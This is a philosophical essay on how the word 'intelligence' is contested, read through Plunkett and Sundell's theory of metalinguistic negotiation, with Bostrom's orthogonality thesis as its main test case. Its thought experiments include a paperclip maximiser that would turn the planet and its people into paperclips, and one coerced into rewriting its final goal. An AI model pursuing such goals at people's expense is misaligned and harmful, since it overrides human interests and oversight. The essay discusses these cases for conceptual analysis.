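# Metalinguistic negotiation over what the word "intelligence" should mean

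## Two senses of "intelligence" and the dispute over final goals

A metalinguistic negotiation is a dispute in which speakers advocate rival views about how a word should be used by using it in conflicting ways. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell developed the theory to explain how two people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word. "Intelligence" is a good test case. Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use the word to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. Others hold that an agent whose final goals are worthless or terrible is not fully intelligent, however skilful it is. The choice may matter outside philosophy, because people who assess AI's risks, fund AI research or write AI laws all rely on the word.

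### Words and concepts

A word is a string of letters or sounds, and a concept is what a speaker uses the word to express. One word can express several concepts. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) gives the example of "complexity" in computer science. The complexity of an algorithm concerns how much time or memory it uses, while the complexity of a neural network is usually the number of its layers. So two engineers could both be right if one called a network complex because it takes days to run and the other called it simple because it has only three layers.

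Carnap, a philosopher of science, found a similar muddle over "probability" in the mid-twentieth century, with scholars attacking one another's definitions. As Chen recounts, Carnap looked instead at what each scholar was trying to define, and found two concepts: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both, so he gave each its own numbered label.

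"Intelligence" has many more than two uses. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists many proposed definitions, some about learning, others about adapting to surroundings or making good use of limited resources. Most of these differences are separate from the dispute over final goals, which is about whether an agent's goals should count towards how intelligent it is.

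### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a "stepping stone" towards a final goal (Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). If someone saves money only to travel, and wants to travel for its own sake, then saving is an instrumental goal and travel is a final goal.

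*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that a machine's final goals need not fall within the fairly narrow range of human ones. One can conceive of an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the digits of pi or maximising the number of paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", which makes the two "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

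The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible. Bostrom does not claim that clever machines will probably have strange goals, or that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goals they want.

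*Orthogonality Thesis*, an explainer on LessWrong, a forum with many posts on AI risk, uses a thought experiment to make the thesis plausible. Suppose that aliens credibly promised humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. The same reasoning would serve an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, so it is hard to see why that agent should be any worse at it.

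### The goal-neutral sense

The paperclip argument works only on a certain understanding of "intelligence", which Bostrom states openly. He uses the word to mean, roughly, "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This sense is goal-neutral because it measures how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are.

Bostrom chose "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept, one that includes more of a standard of good conduct. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says the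 man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent.

Bostrom makes the same move about morality. He argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if there were objective moral facts that moved anyone who fully grasped them to act on them, since a highly intelligent agent might lack some other faculty needed to grasp those facts. This argument depends a good deal on what the word "intelligence" covers. Someone with a richer concept of intelligence would say that an agent without that faculty lacks intelligence.

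He draws the boundary there for a practical reason. Someone who wants to predict what a system will do needs to know how good it is at achieving its goals, and a system can fail every moral standard and still be very powerful.

Legg and Hutter reached a goal-neutral definition in a different way. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, had in common. The definitions repeatedly describe an individual succeeding or failing in an environment it does not fully know. Success implies a goal, but the definitions leave open what the goal is. The psychologist Robert Sternberg makes this explicit in one of the ten, which defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Legg and Hutter condensed these common features into one sentence,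 which they then turned into a mathematical formula: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Because that sentence specifies a "wide range", a chess program that can do nothing but play chess scores poorly however well it plays, so "intelligence" in the goal-neutral sense does not mean narrow skill. But the measure is purely external. Legg and Hutter write that whether a machine understands what it is doing matters to them only insofar as understanding affects its performance.

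The computer scientist Stuart Russell works with much the same concept in *Human Compatible* (2019). For him, an entity is intelligent to the extent that "what it does is likely to ...", given what it has perceived. He applies this even to the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards glucose when it senses more of it, though he does not rate its intelligence highly. Unlike Bostrom and Legg and Hutter, Russell is unhappy with where the definition has led. AI researchers have built machines to be intelligent in just this way, he writes, and "we don't want machines that are intelligent in this sense". He keeps "intelligent" goal-neutral and uses another word, "beneficial", to say what is good about a machine. A machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve our objectives rather than its own.

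### The goal-laden sense

Not everybody understands the word this way. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), an explainer on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, remarks that we tend to assume wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence because that is how we think of intelligent people. A goal-laden sense of "intelligence" builds part of this assumption into the concept. It requires an agent either to reflect well on its final goals or to have good or reasonable ones. These requirements are quite different, and the literature has a clear example of each.

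The weaker demand is that intelligence include the ability to reflect on goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also ask whether the goal is worth having and perhaps revise it. They drew the distinction to attack an argument that AI might wipe out humanity, which they say switches from one sense of intelligence to the other. They point out that writers who warn of superintelligence usually describe it as similar to human intelligence but far greater, and that humans can reflect on their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win.

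They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, which define his problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This comparison does not quite show what they need, because the general gives up only an instrumental goal, the battle, and never asks whether the war is worth winning. The chess player is a better example, though one could reply that beating the child was never the adult's final goal.

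Müller and Cannon think that a human brought up to value only paperclips could come to see past that goal, and they ask why a superintelligent machine with general intelligence should be any less able to. Häggström, a mathematician who replied to their paper, agrees that such a machine could reflect on its final goal but doubts that reflection would change it. The machine would need a standard to judge whether another goal is better, and its only standard is the goal it started with. It would therefore choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be the one it already has.

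Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its final goal. In return, it offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser calculates that it will get more paperclips by giving in, so it rewrites its goal. It has then reflected on a final goal and revised it, as Müller and Cannon require of a general intelligence, while caring only about paperclips throughout the process.

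Häggström concedes that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist but does not claim to have ruled them out. Without an assumption of this kind, an agent's ability to reflect on its goals does not guarantee that those goals will be good.

The stronger version of the goal-laden sense makes good goals part of intelligence itself. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which includes the problem-solving that IQ tests measure, but also the ability to take the perspective of any other mind and to tell the important from the trivial. "Intelligence entails understanding what does - and doesn't - matter," he writes, though he grants that people disagree a great deal about what matters.

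An obvious objection to Pearce is that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but do not care. Pearce replies that they do not really know it. He argues that representing another being's pain adequately means feeling it much as that being does, and that nobody who felt the pain of others as their own could wantonly hurt them. Indifference to suffering is therefore a kind of ignorance, which he sums up as "Full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence." On this view, a machine that filled the universe with paperclips would have only the narrow, rule-following part of intelligence.

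When the website Qualia Computing reprinted the argument as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), a commenter objected that it assumes an artificial mind would model others as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it models itself. The commenter argued that a machine built differently might predict our feelings without sharing them. The person who replied conceded that an AI without consciousness could "take over the world", but said the point was to explain what "a more expansive understanding of intelligence" involves. The two may well have disagreed about how minds work, but by this stage much of their argument was about what should count as intelligence.

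Pearce accepts that "intelligence" in common usage means the ability to achieve goals, which is nearly how Legg and Hutter word it, and he mostly calls his own concept "full-spectrum" intelligence to distinguish the two. Others drop the qualifier and want "intelligence" alone to mean what Pearce means by the longer phrase.

### A, B and the paperclip machine

Suppose two people, A and B, are discussing a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. They agree about everything it can and will do. It can outplan any government and design better factories than any engineer. It can write a competent essay on whether paperclips are worth making, and it will keep making them afterward. If nobody stops it, it will turn the whole planet, including people, into paperclips. A says the machine is superintelligent, while B says nothing devoted to paperclips is intelligent.

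B needs the stronger sense of "intelligence", which takes goals into account, to deny that the machine is intelligent. The machine may well be able to reflect on its final goal, so it could still count as intelligent in the weaker sense.

B differs from some people who sound similar because B agrees with A about the facts. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximiser "a logical contradiction", and B might say the same. But Morari starts by defining intelligence as goal-directed behaviour, and argues that the orthogonality thesis is false of any physical intelligence operating in the real world. Morari, unlike B, therefore disagrees with A about which machines could exist.

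In a podcast debate, Russell argued that the quest for true AI is a great existential risk, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that it is not. According to the LessWrong post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, they spent much of the time on the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple request would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. The post's writer thought that Russell was using the word to mean the power to steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, that Mitchell was using it to mean something closer to friendliness, and that they had no real disagreement about powerful machines.

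That last point may be hasty, because Mitchell's remark can also be read as a prediction that a machine this capable would understand what people meant by their requests. Russell would not have accepted that such understanding makes the machine safe. The example of A and B leaves out any such prediction, so only the argument about the word remains.

With the forecasts gone, A and B may be talking past each other. A means that the machine is extraordinarily good at achieving its goals, B means that it lacks reasonable goals, and each can accept the other's claim. Philosophers call this a merely verbal dispute, one that arises wholly because the parties mean different things by a word. The philosopher David Chalmers tests for such disputes with the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the contested word and see whether they can still find anything to disagree about.

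If the dispute is merely verbal, as suspected, A and B should stop arguing once somebody points out the ambiguity. They could number their concepts, as Carnap did with probability. But suppose they see the ambiguity and carry on. B insists that such a machine should not be called "intelligent", and A answers that B is spoiling a useful term. They understand each other and are not arguing about what the machine will do, so it is much less clear that their dispute is merely verbal.

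## How people disagree by using a word differently

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) argues that A and B need not share a meaning of "intelligent" just because they go on arguing once they have seen the ambiguity in it. Many philosophers would conclude that they must, on the grounds that people who mean different things by a word cannot really disagree when they use it.

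### From disagreement to shared meaning

A famous example of the reasoning Plunkett and Sundell attack comes from *The Language of Morals*, a 1952 book by the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals, and both he and they use "good" as a general word of praise. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell reject the stereotype and use the story only because it has been so influential.) If a cannibal says it is good to collect as many scalps as possible, and the missionary says it is not, most of us would say that they disagree. Hare argued that they couldn't disagree if "good" meant something like "doing no murder" to one and "producing the most scalps" to the other, since both could then be right. He concluded that the word must mean the same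 to both. Because they apply it to such different people, he took the shared meaning to be the favourable attitude it expresses.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar argument with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Earth and Twin Earth are alike, except that a different natural property regulates how people use "good" and "right" on each planet. Some philosophers hold that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use, so "right" would refer to different things on the two planets. Horgan and Timmons object that an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argued about what is right would have a real moral disagreement. They conclude that the word must refer to the same thing on both planets.

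The argument is also used outside ethics. If "Roller coasters are fun" meant only that they are fun for the speaker, someone who replied "No, they're not" would not be contradicting the first speaker, because each would be talking about their own enjoyment. Peter Lasersohn took this as proof that the sentence cannot have that meaning.

Each of these arguments reasons that if two people disagree, they must be contradicting each other, and so must mean the same by their words. Plunkett and Sundell accept that people who contradict each other usually mean the same by their words, but deny that people who disagree must be contradicting each other. If they are right, a theory on which a word's meaning varies between speakers can still explain how those speakers disagree. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had seen no way to do this. His theory of moral language implied that "thrift is a virtue" and "thrift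 is a vice" do not contradict each other, and he accepted the odd consequence that nobody really argues about questions of value.

### Disputes and disagreements

In Plunkett and Sundell's terminology, a dispute is an exchange of words that appears to express a disagreement. A disagreement is a conflict between states of mind, and it can exist without any conversation. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about how to do philosophy, though Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born. President Obama disagreed with his earlier self about gay marriage. The conflict can be between desires as well as beliefs. Someone who used to want to be an astronaut and now wants to be a philosopher is, in a sense, in conflict with his past self.

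Plunkett and Sundell state this as a principle, "Disagreement Requires Conflict in Content". If two people disagree, they accept different things, and nobody could rationally meet the demands of accepting both. These things may be propositions, plans or preferences. Two propositions conflict if they cannot both be true, and two plans conflict if carrying out one would prevent anyone from carrying out the other.

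This principle does not mention words, so it leaves open how people express a disagreement. The most obvious way is to state it. If one person says that a shop opens on Sundays and another says that it does not, the literal contents of their sentences conflict. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute canonical. A dispute is non-canonical if the conflict lies in what the speakers communicate without literally saying it.

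Their simplest example relies on a widely held theory of number words, on which "two" literally means "at least two". "There are two chairs in the room" is then literally true of a room with five chairs, and listeners understand "exactly two" only because a speaker who knew of more would normally mention them. In the example, one student says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies that it has two. The nucleus has exactly two, so on this theory both students have said something literally true. The first is still wrong, because she believes and conveys that there is exactly one.

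Not everyone accepts this theory of number words, so Plunkett and Sundell give another example that doesn't depend on it. Sally is clever but has a short attention span. One person says that Sally was able to solve the last problem on a test, which suggests that she solved it. The other objects that she gave up before reaching it. Both sentences could be literally true, but the speakers plainly disagree about whether Sally solved the problem.

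So people can disagree even when neither has literally said anything false. But the examples don't involve a difference in meaning, since the two students understand "one" and "two" in the same way. A and B understand "intelligent" differently, so their case needs further explanation.

### Saying something about a word by using it

The linguist Chris Barker described the mechanism that Plunkett and Sundell need. In his example, you are at a party abroad, and the physicist Richard Feynman is across the room. You ask your host what counts as tall in this country, and the host answers, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." You can already see how tall Feynman is, so you learn only that the local standard for "tall" is no greater than his height. Usually, a listener already knows the standard and uses such a sentence to learn about someone's height.

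This is metalinguistic usage, which means using a word, without mentioning it, to convey something about how people use it. (To mention a word is to talk about it, as in "'Tall' has four letters".) Nobody in Barker's story disagrees with the host, but Plunkett and Sundell add another guest, who says, "No, Feynman is not tall." The guest and the host agree about Feynman's exact height but disagree about the local standard for "tall". Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic dispute. It is still about a fact, because people in that country already have a rough standard and either the host or the guest has misjudged it.

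There may be no correct standard for applying a word. Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking together. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it is not spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and nothing has settled how hot a chili must be to count as spicy in their kitchen. Each says something true by their own threshold, but also presses the other to adopt that threshold. Oscar accepts that "spicy" should apply to the chili, and Callie accepts that it should not. Those views conflict, so by Plunkett and Sundell's principle Oscar and Callie disagree.

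The conflict is real. If Oscar said openly that they should use the word for this chili, and Callie said that they should not, they would be contradicting each other in the ordinary way. It is hard to see why their views should become compatible just because they leave them unstated.

Two people who agree about how a chili tastes may still argue about whether to call it "spicy", because the label affects what happens to the chili. If both cooks accept that it is spicy, Callie will have trouble justifying another spoonful of chili powder. This effect comes mostly from how people in kitchens treat food they call spicy, and very little from the word's definition. In the same way, colleagues may argue about whether their shared office is "cold" because one of them wants to turn up the heating.

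Oscar and Callie are therefore engaged in a metalinguistic negotiation.

### Negotiating the concept itself

This is easy to accept for words like "spicy" and "tall", because everyone knows that their thresholds change with the situation. In a sense, Oscar and Callie share a meaning, since both use "spicy" for whatever is hotter than some threshold and disagree only about where to put it. Most words, such as "athlete", do not have a threshold that speakers expect to reset in every conversation.

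The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard two people on sports radio argue about a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One thought the racehorse Secretariat belonged on it, and the other replied that Secretariat was not an athlete. In Plunkett and Sundell's version, both know how fast and strong Secretariat was and which races he won. One consistently applies "athlete" to animals as well as people, while the other never applies it to an animal, whatever they know about the animal. How people apply a word is at least part of the evidence for what they mean by it, so the two speakers seem to be expressing different concepts, one that covers horses and one that does not, and each seems to be saying something true. They still disagree about which concept "athlete" should express when people draw up a list like this one.

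One could object that the speakers are really arguing about whether horses deserve this kind of honour. Plunkett and Sundell agree that something like this is probably why the speakers care, but they distinguish why people have an argument from what the argument is about. Suppose Martha and George are shopping for a car and argue about whether Subarus are good cars. They are arguing because they need to decide what to buy, but the argument is about the merits of Subarus. Similarly, two people may argue about the word "athlete" because they disagree about how to honour animals.

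The stakes are higher with a word like "torture". In a policy debate, one speaker follows the United Nations and counts any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other follows a definition the US Justice Department once used, which requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. The first says that waterboarding is torture, and the second denies it. Both may be speaking truly by their own definitions, but they still have to decide which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

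An argument of this kind can also have a right answer. Suppose that in a biology class, a plant biologist says the tomato is a fruit and a chef says it isn't. Each is right by their own concept. The biologist's concept is better for the class because it groups things that belong together in nature, though the chef's may be better for planning a dinner. The chef is therefore mistaken if he recommends his concept to the class, even though what he literally says is true.

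Plunkett and Sundell can offer a different account of Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that "morally right" means something like "maximising total well-being" on Earth, and something like "in accord with the categorical imperative", Immanuel Kant's supreme principle of morality, on Twin Earth. Bob, from Earth, says that it is often morally right to lie to make people happy. Chris, from Twin Earth, says that it never is. Both statements are literally true, given what each speaker means. But people on both planets use "morally right" to decide how to treat others and what to hold them responsible for, and Bob and Chris disagree about which concept people should use for these decisions. They disagreed about this before they met, because each already had a view. Once they talk, they can also disagree about which concept the words "morally right" should express.

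Plunkett and Sundell claim only that this account of Bob and Chris is plausible, which is enough to block a quick inference from disagreement to shared meaning. They see a similarity between their account and Charles Stevenson's work on "persuasive definitions" from the 1930s, but they do not adopt his theory of what moral words mean.

They also admit that the account has difficulty with the most basic evaluative words. It says that Oscar and Callie disagree about how they *should* use "spicy". If two people were disputing the meaning of "should" itself, this explanation would rely on the very word in dispute. Perhaps people who genuinely disagree about such basic matters do have to share a meaning. That would restore some of the force of Hare's argument if "good" is one of the basic words. Philosophers have not agreed on which words are basic, but most of the words that people argue about,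 such as "athlete" and "torture", are not plausible candidates.

### What counts as a metalinguistic negotiation

Plunkett and Sundell (2023) later set out the categories more carefully in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*. A descriptive metalinguistic dispute is about how people use a word or what it means, like the dispute over whether Feynman is tall by local standards. A normative one, which they call a "metalinguistic negotiation", is about how people should use the word or what it should mean, like the disputes over the chili and Secretariat. These normative questions belong to conceptual ethics, the study of which concepts we should use and what our words should mean.

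People can also argue about these questions openly, which is not metalinguistic negotiation in this sense. In *Metalinguistic Proposals*, Hansen describes a talk from the early 1980s in which an expert from the RAND Corporation recommended saying "keyboarding" instead of "typing". Managers thought of typing as low-status secretarial work, and the expert hoped they would be more willing to learn it under another name. Hansen calls this a metalinguistic proposal. Anyone who rejected it would be contradicting what the expert literally said, so their dispute would be canonical.

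It can be hard to tell from the outside, even from the grammar, whether a dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. When people object to something other than the literal content of a sentence, they often use "not" in a special way. In "He's not happy; he's ecstatic!", the speaker accepts that the man is happy but complains that "happy" is too weak. "He's unhappy; he's ecstatic!" would not get this across. But "Secretariat is not an athlete" sounds like an ordinary denial, and "Secretariat is a non-athlete" would do just as well. This can make the dispute look as if it is simply about the horse.

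Plunkett and Sundell reply that listeners look for the special reading only when the ordinary one would be contradictory. "He's not happy; he's ecstatic!" cannot be an ordinary denial, because nobody can be ecstatic without being happy. But a speaker can deny without contradiction that Secretariat is an athlete, on the grounds that the word applies only to people. Their theory therefore predicts that this denial will take the ordinary form, so grammar cannot settle the matter either way. A listener has to work out what each speaker means by the word, and that depends in part on a general theory of how much of what people communicate is part of the literal meaning of their words.

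This may be why Plunkett and Sundell are cautious about individual cases. They have applied the idea to disputes about morality, law, art and metaphysics, including disputes among philosophers, but write that they have rarely tried to show that a particular dispute is definitely a metalinguistic negotiation.

### How negotiations differ

Plunkett and Sundell used the same few examples so often in their early papers that they worried readers would get too narrow an idea of the theory. In their 2023 paper, they describe four ways metalinguistic negotiations differ.

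People have different motives for arguing about how to use a word. Two people who are opening a restaurant together may argue about whether their chili is "spicy" because they have to write a menu, and they probably expect to agree in the end. Speakers on sports radio may not expect to agree. Others argue about a word to show which group they belong to, or just for fun, as when friends debate whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Some do it to intimidate somebody, as when Crocodile Dundee tells a man with a blade, "That's not a knife. This is a knife." People may also be unaware of their own motives.

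The philosopher Matthew Shields criticised the theory for assuming that people in these disputes act in good faith. Plunkett and Sundell reply that the theory never required good faith, since ordinary negotiations can be hostile or unfair, and one party may have far more power than the other. They add that "negotiation" is only a label, so the theory does not depend on how closely these disputes resemble other negotiations.

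Negotiations also differ in their audience. The restaurant owners are talking only to each other, though customers will eventually read the menu. The radio speakers may care much more about persuading the listeners than about persuading each other, like candidates in a televised debate.

The scope of a negotiation is the range of situations in which a speaker wants people to adopt the proposed usage. An estate agent and a couple may agree on what "walkable" should mean for the couple's house hunt, without expecting anyone else to follow them. Two city planners may debate whether a patch of grass behind a dumpster counts as "usable open space", and expect their answer to guide later decisions only in that city. A political theorist arguing about what "democracy" requires may want all theorists, and perhaps all citizens, to use the word her way. The audience need not be the people whose usage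 the speaker wants to change. For example, someone can tell non-biologists how biologists should use a term.

Some writers have assumed that metalinguistic negotiation is always local. Rachel Sterken, for example, describes its aim as settling what a word should mean in a given exchange, and contrasts it with attempts to change the language of a whole community. Plunkett and Sundell reply that a single argument on the radio can be an attempt to change how everybody uses "athlete", though they do not show that such attempts often succeed.

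Speakers may make different kinds of normative claim. One person might be asking how we morally ought to use "torture", while another asks which use would best promote knowledge. If both also have a view on what the word should mean all things considered, they can disagree about that. If they don't, each could be right about a different question, and Plunkett and Sundell concede that they may not disagree. So two people who make claims about how a word should be used may not be disagreeing, because they might mean different things by "should".

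Plunkett and Sundell are less sure of this last kind of variation than of the others. They leave open whether people use words metalinguistically to convey that a usage would be good or virtuous, rather than that others should adopt it.

### The objection from externalism

The account of the Secretariat dispute depends on the two speakers meaning different things by "athlete", and the evidence that they do is that they apply the word differently. But many philosophers accept semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Somebody who cannot tell gold from fool's gold still means gold by "gold", because what the word refers to depends partly on experts and on the metal itself. Perhaps "athlete" likewise has a single meaning in the speakers' community, whatever either of them thinks. If so, one of them has said something false about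 Secretariat, and the dispute is canonical.

Plunkett and Sundell reply, first, that the speakers can disagree even if they mean different things. This claim doesn't assume that they do mean different things. An externalist may explain the disagreement differently and may have good independent reasons for externalism, but the mere fact that the speakers disagree is not one of them.

Plunkett and Sundell also argue that even externalists must accept that metalinguistic negotiation sometimes occurs. Suppose a British speaker says that a restaurant's burgers come with chips, meaning french fries, and an American says that they do not, meaning potato chips. If neither has noticed the difference between their dialects, their dispute is merely verbal and there is no point in continuing it. Now suppose that the two work for the same catering company, know each other's dialects and what comes with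 the burgers, and are deciding how to word the menu. They might have the same exchange, and this time it would make sense, because they disagree about how the company should use "chips". No plausible externalist would say that "chips" means the same in both dialects, so externalists must also treat this exchange as metalinguistic negotiation. Plunkett and Sundell see no reason to limit it to disputes between dialects.

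This argument is convincing, but it does not settle the Secretariat case. The two caterers come from communities that have long used "chips" differently, whereas the radio speakers may well belong to the same community. An externalist could say that meanings differ when whole communities use a word differently, but that an individual who departs from their own community's usage is usually just mistaken. Plunkett and Sundell think that any line drawn before looking at the details of each case would be arbitrary. But this line seems reasonable enough, and they rely on something like it themselves when they say that the difference over "chips" is too widespread for an externalist to explain away.

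Even if the externalist is right about "athlete", the speakers could still be negotiating. Someone might know that the word, as English speakers use it, applies only to humans, and call Secretariat an athlete anyway in the hope of changing that. He would be saying something literally false, but he would still disagree with the other speaker about how people should use the word. According to the 2023 paper, a single exchange can express more than one disagreement. So externalism gives a reason to doubt that both speakers are telling the truth, but not that people can argue about how to use a word by using it.

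### The objection that it explains too little

The philosopher Teresa Marques accepts that metalinguistic negotiations exist and matter. But in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) argues that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for a genuine dispute about value. Her main target is a later paper that Sundell wrote alone, in which he proposed that "beautiful" and "tasty" work much like "tall" and that their meanings contain nothing evaluative. On his view, disputes about beauty seem evaluative only because people are negotiating over how to use the word.

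Marques argues that a metalinguistic negotiation is not sufficient for a dispute about beauty. In Marques's imagined example, an art critic who knows little about art has always refused to praise a certain painter's work, although her paintings are exceptional. The painter seduces him, and he then writes that her painting is beautiful, for reasons that have nothing to do with its aesthetic qualities. Marques argues that if nothing in the meaning of "beautiful" requires an aesthetic standard, people can negotiate over the word without appealing to one, and so without disputing about beauty.

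Plunkett and Sundell can accept much of this. They allow that people can enter a metalinguistic negotiation, like any other dispute, for bad reasons. A critic in love could equally well lie about a painting's age. Their theory also does not imply that every negotiation over "beautiful" concerns beauty, any more than it implies that every negotiation over "athlete" concerns sporting merit. Still, Marques is right that something has to make a dispute an aesthetic one, and if the meaning of "beautiful" does not, something else must. The 2013 paper suggests an approach, since Bob and Chris disagree about which concept should play a certain role in deciding how to live. A similar account of beauty would have to say what role "beautiful" plays in people's lives and why that role is aesthetic.

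Marques has a simpler argument that negotiation is not necessary. Two people who have never spoken may agree about a painting's colours and composition but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They have no common project that requires them to use "beautiful" in the same way, and neither needs a view on how people should use it. She also cites experiments in which aesthetic adjectives did not behave like "tall" or "long". The standards for aesthetic adjectives seem fairly stable, so people can call a statue beautiful without first working out what counts as beautiful in that conversation.

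The case of Bob and Chris answers part of this. They have a disagreement in conceptual ethics before they meet, because each already has a view about which concept should guide action. They are not yet engaged in a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a kind of dispute and so requires them to talk. The case does not help with two people who share a concept of beauty but judge the painting differently. Their disagreement is about the painting, and we can explain it without appealing to a view about words or concepts.

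This is a serious problem for Sundell's proposal that metalinguistic negotiation accounts for the evaluative side of disputes about beauty and taste. It is a much smaller problem for the 2013 paper, in which Plunkett and Sundell say that not every dispute about value is a metalinguistic negotiation. Marques only conjectures that her conclusion extends beyond aesthetics to other kinds of value. The theory can therefore explain how people who mean different things by a word may still disagree, but anyone who applies it to a particular dispute has to show that the speakers do mean different things, or at least that they care how others use the word.

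## Reading the "intelligence" dispute as a disagreement about the word

A says that the paperclip machine is superintelligent, and B says that nothing devoted to paperclips is intelligent. There are at least four ways to read this exchange. A and B may share one concept of intelligence and disagree about whether the machine falls under it, which would make their dispute canonical. They may be talking past each other. They may disagree about how English speakers use the word "intelligent". Or they may disagree about how people should use it, in which case the dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. A and B would say the same sentences in all four cases, so the evidence for one reading over another has to come from the rest of their conversation.

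### Four readings of the paperclip exchange

If A and B share a concept, at least one of them has said something false about the machine. Such disagreements usually happen because people have different information. For example, B might doubt that a machine with such a silly goal could outplan a government, and would back down after seeing it happen. But A and B already agree about everything the machine can and will do, so a difference in information cannot be why they are still arguing.

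A shared concept may also be hard to apply. Two judges can agree on all the facts of a case and the legal definition of negligence but disagree about whether a driver was negligent. Perhaps A and B both use "intelligent" for whatever makes a mind good at thinking, although neither can say exactly what it is. They would then treat any definition as an attempt to describe what they are both already talking about, and would reject a stipulated definition as changing the subject.

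We can test whether the dispute is about the word by imagining that B gives in. Suppose B has always believed that governments should take advice from anything more intelligent than a human being, and A eventually persuades B to call the machine intelligent. If B's concept has stayed the same, B now has a reason to think that governments should take the machine's advice. If B has only adopted A's meaning, the old belief used the word in a different sense and implies nothing about the machine. B would most likely say, "Fine, it's intelligent, but nobody should listen to it." That would suggest that B had changed how they use the word without learning anything about the machine.

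Whether people are talking past each other is easier to test. Rudolph (2023) points out in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* that a merely verbal dispute ends once somebody reveals the difference in meaning, whereas a negotiation continues. If A and B were only talking past each other, both would accept a stipulated definition, or two new words, because neither would care which concept the old word stood for.

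The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed another test, in which each party imagines that the other belongs to a community where everybody talks as the other does. If each would grant that the other speaks truly in that community's language, Hirsch counts the dispute as merely verbal. A and B would both grant this, but so would the two caterers who argued about "chips", and they really disagreed about how to word a menu. So even if Hirsch's test shows that A and B are not contradicting each other about the machine, they may still have something to argue about.

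If A and B disagree about how English speakers use "intelligent", they should be looking at dictionaries and surveys. Legg and Hutter's comparison of ten definitions would be good evidence for A, at least about how psychologists use the word. B might reply with a survey of the general public. Whoever was wrong would concede, or they would find that different groups use the word differently and stop arguing.

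Rudolph gives an example that shows how close this is to a negotiation. Two people argue about whether Buffalo, New York, is in the American Midwest. In one version, both mean to follow the US Bureau of Labor Statistics definition, but one wrongly believes that it includes western New York, so they can settle the argument by looking it up. In the other version, both know that the official definition leaves Buffalo out, but one thinks the city's industrial history and dialect make it Midwestern anyway, and no reference book will settle that. B's case is like the second version if B says, "I know that AI researchers use the word that way, and they shouldn't."

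A metalinguistic negotiation is therefore the most plausible reading of the dispute if A and B agree about the machine, understand each other and would give the same report of how people talk, yet still reject each other's use of the word. Each might accept the other's definition for the sake of argument, but not permanently. To defend their own definitions, A will say that the goal-neutral sense is useful for predicting what machines will do, and B will say that it leaves out something that ought to matter to anyone who calls a mind intelligent.

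### A formal picture

Rudolph also offers a way to state exactly what such people disagree about. She starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of conversation, in which speakers share a common ground, the set of assumptions they all take for granted. Stalnaker represents the common ground as a set of possible worlds, which are the ways things could be if those assumptions are true. When speakers accept an assertion, they remove every world in which it is false. Two speakers disagree if accepting both of their assertions would leave no worlds.

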